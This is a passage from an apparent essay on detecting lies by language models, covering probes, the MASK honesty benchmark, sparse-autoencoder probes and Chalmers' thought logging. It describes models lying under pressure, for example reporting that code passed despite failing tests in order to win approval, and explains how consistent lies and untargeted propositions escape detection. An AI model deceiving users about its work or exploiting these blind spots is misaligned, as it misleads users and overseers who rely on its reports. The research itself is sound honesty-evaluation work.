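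A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use. Checking whether the model uses it requires interventions, which are harder to interpret when the model is lying. If a model is lying about its code, what it says doesn't match what it believes, so removing the belief might not change the statement. The assessor would have to look for other effects, such as whether the model goes back to fix the program or avoids running the tests again.

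Finally, each probe covers one proposition, so an assessor can catch only the lies that someone thought to look for.

### Asking again without the pressure

The behavioural solution is to ask the model the same question when it has no reason to lie. The MASK benchmark does this with 1,500 examples. Each pairs a proposition, such as that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, with a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false about it. Ren and colleagues also ask the model about the proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two indirect questions to check consistency. Another language model converts all the answers into values that a program can compare.

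Ren and colleagues tested 30 models in early 2025. They list lying rates for ten of them, ranging from 26.6 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 percent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but lower honesty scores (−0.60). The lower honesty scores could partly result from the scoring, because only a model with a consistent belief can be counted as lying, and larger models gave consistent answers more often. Leaving out the examples without a consistent belief, as Ren and colleagues do in another analysis, would avoid this.

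This method needs no access to the model's activations and no view about vehicles. It is especially simple when the prompt contains the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that MASK has no belief questions for one of its six categories, in which the prompt privately gives the model the facts. If a model has a test log showing three failures and reports that everything passed, the assessor can assume the model believes the log, although the model may have overlooked it.

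If there is no log, the assessor has to question the model. But a model answering a neutral question in a new conversation isn't in the state it was in when it told the user that the code passed. Its answer is evidence of what it is disposed to say, and perhaps of a standing belief, but not direct evidence of what it was representing when it made that claim. More seriously, a model that gives the same false answer every time will appear to believe it. The method therefore works best for lies told under temporary pressure and worst for lies the model tells consistently.

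Ren and colleagues checked their results by asking GPT-4o, after it had responded under pressure, whether it had lied. Its reports agreed with the benchmark in 83.6 percent of the cases where it was clearly honest or dishonest. This check on the scoring is useful but also behavioural, so a model that lied in both places would pass.

### Latents and simple probes compared

An assessor who wants to read internal states still has to choose between a probe and latents. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mostly using Gemma 2 9B. One task was to tell whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. Another, closer to what an honesty assessor needs, was to tell whether an answer to a science question was correct.

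To build an SAE probe, they trained a classifier on the latents, usually 16 or 128, whose average activity differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They compared it with five standard methods applied directly to the activations. They simulated a researcher who has to choose a method before seeing the test data, because trying many SAE probes and reporting the best would have exaggerated their value. They measured how well this researcher did with and without SAE probes among the options.

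With ordinary amounts of data, the researcher chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result got slightly worse. SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement when there were few examples, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. Simple methods found misleading patterns and faulty labels in the data about as well as SAE probes, which had seemed better at this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the paper, calls the results "substantially more negative" than the group's earlier ones.

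The most relevant test for honesty used eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, for example by being in another language. An assessor would face a similar shift, since the lies available for training are the ones somebody could identify. On these tasks, SAE probes often did worse than an ordinary linear classifier, partly because some of the selected latents were irrelevant. The eight latents selected for detecting the phrase "living room", for example, included one for materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant latent improved the results on two of the three tasks examined this way.

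Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a similar result in 2025 on a task closer to safety work. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts when the test prompts differed from those used in training. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found very effective and which needed little compute. Partly because of this, the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

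These results concern a few models and SAE designs, and detecting a harmful request is a different task from detecting a lie. But they remove the main practical reason for accepting verdicts that depend on the choice of dictionary, which was that latents might detect such things better than probes. SAEs still have the advantage of finding candidates that nobody has thought of. An assessor could use a dictionary to decide what to look for, then train a probe to detect it.

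### Labelling the test cases

Measuring how well a lie detector works requires examples where it is already clear whether the model lied. Deciding that requires knowing what the model believed, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

Ren and colleagues reduced the problem through their choice of examples. They excluded prompts such as "Say that the Moon is made of cheese", since a model that obeys isn't deceiving anyone, and prompts that claim there is new evidence, since these might change the model's beliefs. They built the intention to mislead into the scenarios and did not check for it separately. Their hand labels for 150 examples matched the automated labels 86.4 percent of the time.

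Some cases have no clear label even when researchers know exactly how the model was trained. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false law of gravity. Suppose the model tells a student that the law is true. It used the law in its calculations, which suggests that it is sincere, but it rejected the law when checking for errors, which suggests that it is lying. A detector's accuracy on clear cases is little evidence of how it would do on cases like this.

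### Logging every thought

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, David Chalmers proposes a more ambitious goal, which he calls thought logging. A thought-logging system would take a full description of an AI system's workings and produce a running list of its attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning, a judgement with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and the resulting goal of making that move. An assessor with a complete log could compare everything a model said with everything it believed, and find relevant facts it had left out. Ren and colleagues' benchmark covers false statements but not omissions.

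Chalmers points out that a complete log is probably impossible, because a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. He suggests limiting the log to currently active attitudes, to the most significant ones on some scale, or to those that match a search.

Each of these limits affects how much the log presupposes. Listing only active attitudes still requires a way to tell them apart. Limiting the list by significance requires a scale, and if the assessor chooses it, the length of the list depends on the assessor. The search is the easiest to justify, since the assessor asks about a particular proposition and gets an answer, but it is in effect a large collection of probes and can miss whatever nobody asks about.

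The number of beliefs in a log may also be arbitrary without causing any harm. Suppose a model believes that its program fails on Windows and that it passes on Linux. One log could list these as two beliefs, and another could combine them into one. A reader could use either log to answer the same questions about what the model believes and to catch the same lies. Comparing the model's statements with its beliefs therefore doesn't require counting the beliefs. Chalmers himself says that a system can have propositional attitudes such as beliefs without being built from sentence-like parts.

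He also describes an extension called reason logging, which would record which attitudes led to which others, and this does require beliefs to be separable. Suppose the model decides to tell the user that the program works. It made a careless mistake if it was thinking only of the Linux result, but it lied if it was thinking of the Windows failure and wanted approval anyway. The log with a single combined belief can't record this difference. As in Clouseau's case of the hotel and the train, an assessor who wants to know why a model said something false needs to know which belief caused the statement, and that requires the model to have states that can cause behavior separately.

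Chalmers notes that the steps some models write out before they answer are often inaccurate about the model's real reasons and probably leave out important attitudes. These steps seem to supply such a log, since each is a sentence that anyone can count, but we can't infer from the number of sentences how many separate states produced the text.
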